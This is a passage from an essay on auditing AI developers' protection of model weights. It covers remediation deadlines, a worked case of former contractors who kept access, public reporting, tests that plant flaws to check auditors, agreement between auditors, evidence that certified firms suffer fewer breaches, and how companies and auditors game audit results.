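Each grade needs one deadline for blocking use of the weakness and another for repairing its cause. These might be one day and seven days for a critical finding, and three days and 30 days for a high one. A developer that needs longer can offer a *compensating control*, a different safeguard that blocks the same attack in the meantime. The auditor should test the control before lowering the grade, and give it an expiry date.

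If some risk remains after the repair, a named person should accept it in writing for a fixed period. For a high finding, the board's committee should do this. Nobody should be able to accept an open critical finding. Accepting a risk doesn't change the verdict, so the report still records the requirement as "not met".

The consequences of missing a deadline depend on who ordered the audit. The government-run regime that Mitch and colleagues outline would use corrective action plans, graduated penalties, suspension of operations and public disclosure. A private auditor has none of these powers, so the contract should at least let the auditor report missed deadlines directly to the board.

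### Three contractors who kept their access

Suppose an auditor is checking the statement "nobody who has stopped working for the company can read any stored copy of the weights". On 2 March the auditor compares the accounts that can read one weight store with departure lists from payroll and from the firms that supply contractors. Three accounts belong to contractors who left on 14 November. While the auditor watches, an administrator tries to open a dummy file in the store with each account. All three attempts succeed, so the statement is false.

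Next, the auditor tries to find out whether anyone used the accounts. The store's logs show no reads, but the company deletes logs after 90 days, so there is no record of the first 18 days after the contractors left. The device that limits outgoing data has a year of daily totals, which show nothing unusual. A large theft is therefore unlikely, but a small one could be hidden in ordinary traffic. The auditor marks whether anybody read the weights as "not determined" and opens a separate finding about the logs.

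The developer argues for a medium grade because a former contractor would have to get past both the remote login and the outgoing limit. But the auditor gets through the remote login with the same three accounts, which the developer had left open there for the same reason. The outgoing limit has passed its own test, so it is the only remaining safeguard, and the grade is high.

| Date | What happens |
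|---|---|
| 2 March | The developer disables the accounts, cancels their keys and ends any open sessions. The auditor confirms that none of them works. |
| 6 March | The developer finds the cause: contractors' end dates never reach the access system. A search for the same fault turns up two more open accounts, on a code server. |
| 9 March | As a compensating control, an employee starts comparing the suppliers' lists with open accounts every morning. The auditor plants a fictitious departure, and the employee catches it. |
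| 30 March | The developer makes every contractor's account expire after 30 days unless a manager renews it, and links the suppliers' end dates to the access system. |
| 1 April | The auditor sets up three fictitious contractors whose work ends that day. All three lose access on time. |
| 30 June | The auditor checks all 41 contractors who have left since the repair. None kept access, and the auditor closes the finding. |

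Disabling the three accounts took minutes. If the auditor had closed the finding then, the next contractor to leave would probably have kept access too.

The requirement is still "not met" for the year because the control failed during part of that year. The board's committee also has to accept the risk that somebody read the weights during the 18 days without logs, since no repair can undo such access.

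### What to tell the board, the regulator and the public

Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board and the relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary, which the auditor would attest is fair. In a security audit, the auditor should also tell the board's committee about critical findings on the day it confirms them. A regulator could read the most sensitive pages at the developer's site.

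An illustrative public summary might read:

> Between January and June the auditor tested 64 requirements against a criminal group with a budget of $1 million. The company met 57 and did not meet four. The auditor could not determine whether it met the other three, because no reliable test exists. One failure, involving former workers' access, was of high severity, and the company fixed it within 30 days. No critical finding is open. The auditor did not visit one rented data centre, because its owner refused access.

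This shows a customer or legislator what the auditor checked, what went wrong and what the auditor never saw, without naming any machine, account or supplier.

The timing of publication can also help attackers. *Clubbing Seals* (Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, 2014) studied security seals, badges that websites display after passing a security company's scan. Most of the ten providers examined hid the seal if the site didn't fix a flaw in time, so anyone who checked the seals every day could see which sites had probably just become vulnerable. The researchers did this for two months with 8,302 sites and saw the seals on 333 of them appear or disappear.

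Brundage and colleagues suggest that a mature system could include a public tracker of each AI company's audit conclusions, updated as material changes occur. If an entry changed on the day an auditor found a serious weakness, the tracker would have the same problem as the seals. Publishing on fixed dates would avoid this. The auditor could leave out details of an unrepaired finding for up to 90 days, then disclose its severity and general subject. Without that limit, a developer could keep a failure secret by never repairing it.

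### Planting flaws to test the certifiers

An auditor can also be wrong, and one way to find out how often is to have them audit a system with known faults. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) did this in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* with services that scan online shops for compliance with the card industry's rules. Shops need a remote scan every quarter, and most smaller ones never have an on-site audit.

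The researchers built a realistic online shop with 35 flaws, 29 of them detectable from outside. Under the payment card industry's rules, a shop had to fix 26 of those 29 to be certified. The researchers tried six scanning services, four of them approved by the PCI Security Standards Council. After each scan, they repaired only what the service required, then scanned again, until it certified the shop.

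| Service | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left at certification |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 (approved) | 21 | 7 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 (approved, sharing one scanning system) | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 (approved) | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 (not approved) | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 (not approved) | 7 | 25 |

All six services certified a shop that still had serious flaws. None detected that the shop accepted login details over an unencrypted connection, or that an attacker could manipulate its database through the login page. Scanner 2 reported a database flaw, but it was a false alarm caused by the currency menu. The services did test the shop, whose logs recorded between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests from each.

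All six services detected that the database was reachable from the internet, which is an automatic failure under the Council's guidelines, but only two demanded a repair.

Rahaman and colleagues then wrote a scanner that could check live sites for 17 of the flaws without disrupting them. They ran it on 1,203 sites that take card payments, and 86 per cent had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. The researchers assumed that most of these sites had passed a scan, because banks require it, but couldn't confirm this. The figure also depends heavily on one flaw, a missing integrity check on scripts loaded from elsewhere, which affected 760 sites. More obvious dangers were less common. For example, 169 sites failed to redirect visitors to an encrypted connection, and 59 exposed their database to the internet.

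The Council told the researchers that it routinely warns or removes scanning companies after complaints, and that it keeps changing the test sites it uses to approve them. Since March 2025, the card standard has also required companies that run their own payment pages to list the scripts on them and assure each script's integrity, which addresses the most common flaw in the survey. But there seems to be no published repeat of the scanner experiment, so it is unclear whether the scanning services have improved.

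The seal providers did no better in 2014. Van Goethem and colleagues planted 12 flaws in an online shop and bought or tried eight providers' services. The best found five of the 11 flaws it claimed to cover, and two found none. The researchers also asked 1,000 owners of certified sites for permission to attack them. They spent up to eight hours on each of nine sites whose owners agreed and found severe flaws in seven, though these nine may not be typical. When they sent a message containing the word "don't" through one certified shop's contact form, the apostrophe caused a database error that revealed a flaw.

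Both experiments tested mostly automatic remote scans, so they don't show how well a human auditor inside a company would do. An AI developer could use the same method to find out. Before an audit, someone independent of both sides could plant 20 harmless faults around dummy data, such as a leftover account, an unlisted cable or a gap in a log. They could also add some safe oddities to count false alarms. If the auditors found 14 of the 20 faults, their detection rate for faults of that kind would probably be between 46 and 88 per cent. Even a range that wide would be enough to expose a very poor audit. The person who planted the faults should keep a list and remove every one afterwards.

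### Whether two assessors agree

The payment-card results also show how much assessors can differ. The six services produced five sets of results, because two shared a system. Of the 29 flaws, seven appeared in all five sets, seven appeared in none, and 15 appeared in some but not others. A shop's choice of service could therefore determine whether it learned about a flaw.

Human security auditors may agree more or less often. Nuclear inspectors and plant operators have disagreed over what the same controls require, but that doesn't show how often two auditors working independently would agree.

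Brundage and colleagues suggest two ways to measure agreement between auditors. Giving two auditors the same evidence shows whether they judge it the same way. Having a separate auditor repeat the work with equivalent access also tests whether the original auditor collected the right evidence. Repeating a whole audit would expose the developer's defences to another team, so it makes sense to repeat only the checks on the few most important controls.

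Suppose two teams separately check 100 determination statements. Both mark 88 true and four false. They disagree about the other eight, with each team marking four of them false. They agree 92 per cent of the time, which sounds excellent. But each team found only eight failures, so two teams that distributed their failures at random would still agree about 85 per cent of the time. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

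kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The result is about 0.46, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each team found eight failures, but only four were the same, so they found 12 between them. If all 12 are real and the teams worked independently, the fish-counting method used earlier for missing accounts gives an estimate of 16 failures in total (8 × 8 ÷ 4), about four of which neither team found.

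The teams should review each disagreement afterwards, because it may come from a vague instruction that can be rewritten. But both teams can agree and still be wrong, just as every scanner missed the same seven flaws.

### Whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches

The most favourable figures come from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that certifies five basic technical controls. *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), cites 2022 insurance data showing that certified organisations made 80 per cent fewer claims than others with the same policy. A government speech given the day the evaluation came out, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, put the reduction in the likelihood of a claim at 92 per cent.

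These differences are large, but DSIT acknowledges that organisations that seek certification may already be more predisposed to good security. The basic certificate also relies on a verified self-assessment, and only the "Plus" version adds independent testing, so the figures aren't clear evidence about audits.

Van Goethem and colleagues matched 2,238 sites that had seals with 2,238 sites of similar type and popularity that didn't, and checked both groups for nine signs of good or bad security practice. Only three signs differed significantly between the groups, and the sites without seals did better on two of them. The study measured visible precautions, not break-ins.

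The best evidence on incidents concerns security controls rather than certificates. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues studied 993 firms using an official survey of Israeli businesses in 2020 and 2021. Firms with more controls reported more incidents, probably because firms buy protection after an attack and attractive targets buy more of it.

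To separate cause from effect, the researchers used a government security directive from 2017. They reasoned that firms that had fully followed it were more likely to have had controls in place before the incidents in the survey. They then estimated the effect of controls using only the differences in firms' controls that compliance with the directive explained. For the firms at greatest risk, adopting a full set of six basic controls reduced the estimated probability of an incident from 80 to 42 per cent.

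The raw difference behind these estimates is much smaller. Of the firms that had fully followed the directive, 42 per cent had an incident, compared with 49 per cent of the rest, and the firms that had followed it had only about one more control on average. If those firms were also more careful in ways the survey didn't measure, the method would overstate the controls' effect. The firms reported their own controls, and "incidents" included attempted attacks. Still, the study makes it more plausible that ordinary controls reduce ordinary attacks. Gandal and colleagues also cite research in which US hospitals that invested in security before a breach were less likely to suffer a later one.

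Comparing audit results with later thefts would be the most direct test of whether audits work, but there are too few AI developers and perhaps too few thefts. Suppose a good audit result halves the yearly chance of theft from 10 to 5 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about 430 company-years with good results and 430 with bad ones. With six developers, that would take more than 140 years. Some thefts would also go unnoticed, especially at companies with poor monitoring, which would make those companies look safer.

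Researchers could instead compare audit results with events that happen more often, such as delays in removing access, unauthorised connections or successful simulated attacks. If companies with good audit results had no fewer of these events, the audit would probably be measuring the wrong things. Even if they had fewer, an intelligence service might still find them just as easy to steal from.

### When people optimise for the result

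If a good audit result brings customers or keeps a regulator away, people will work to get one, and some of that work won't improve security. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the idea that people who must meet a target will pursue the measure and neglect what it was meant to measure. If a board rewards quick repairs, for example, staff can split one difficult finding into ten easy ones and close nine in a week.

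The organization being audited can also prepare for the inspection. Van Goethem and colleagues noticed that the seal providers' scans always came from the same ranges of network addresses. A dishonest site could therefore show the scanner clean pages and everyone else malicious ones. At an AI developer, staff could secure the cluster that the auditor visits every year and neglect the others.

Auditors can also have a commercial incentive to be lenient. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a scanning company in the card industry may lose customers to a more lenient competitor if it fails many shops. They thought this was fixable because a central body approves the scanning companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body to oversee AI auditors. It could repeat some audits and withdraw accreditation from firms that do poor work.

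Other defences can go into the audit itself. The board can pair each measure with one that exposes the obvious way to game it. For example, it can pair the average repair time with the share of repairs that fail a retest six months later. The auditor can also give the pass rules to a third party before testing, so that neither side can change them after seeing the results. Publishing the requirement but keeping the particular test secret makes the test harder to prepare for. But a developer can't check whether a secret test is fair, and results from different tests are hard to compare. To reduce these problems, the auditor could reveal each test after using it and repeat a few of them every year.

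Simulated attacks are probably the hardest part of an audit to game, because measures that hinder ten skilled testers usually hinder a thief too. But a developer could still game one by working out which file is the dummy and guarding it better than the real weights. The auditor should therefore compare the permissions, alarms and storage of the two before the attack begins.
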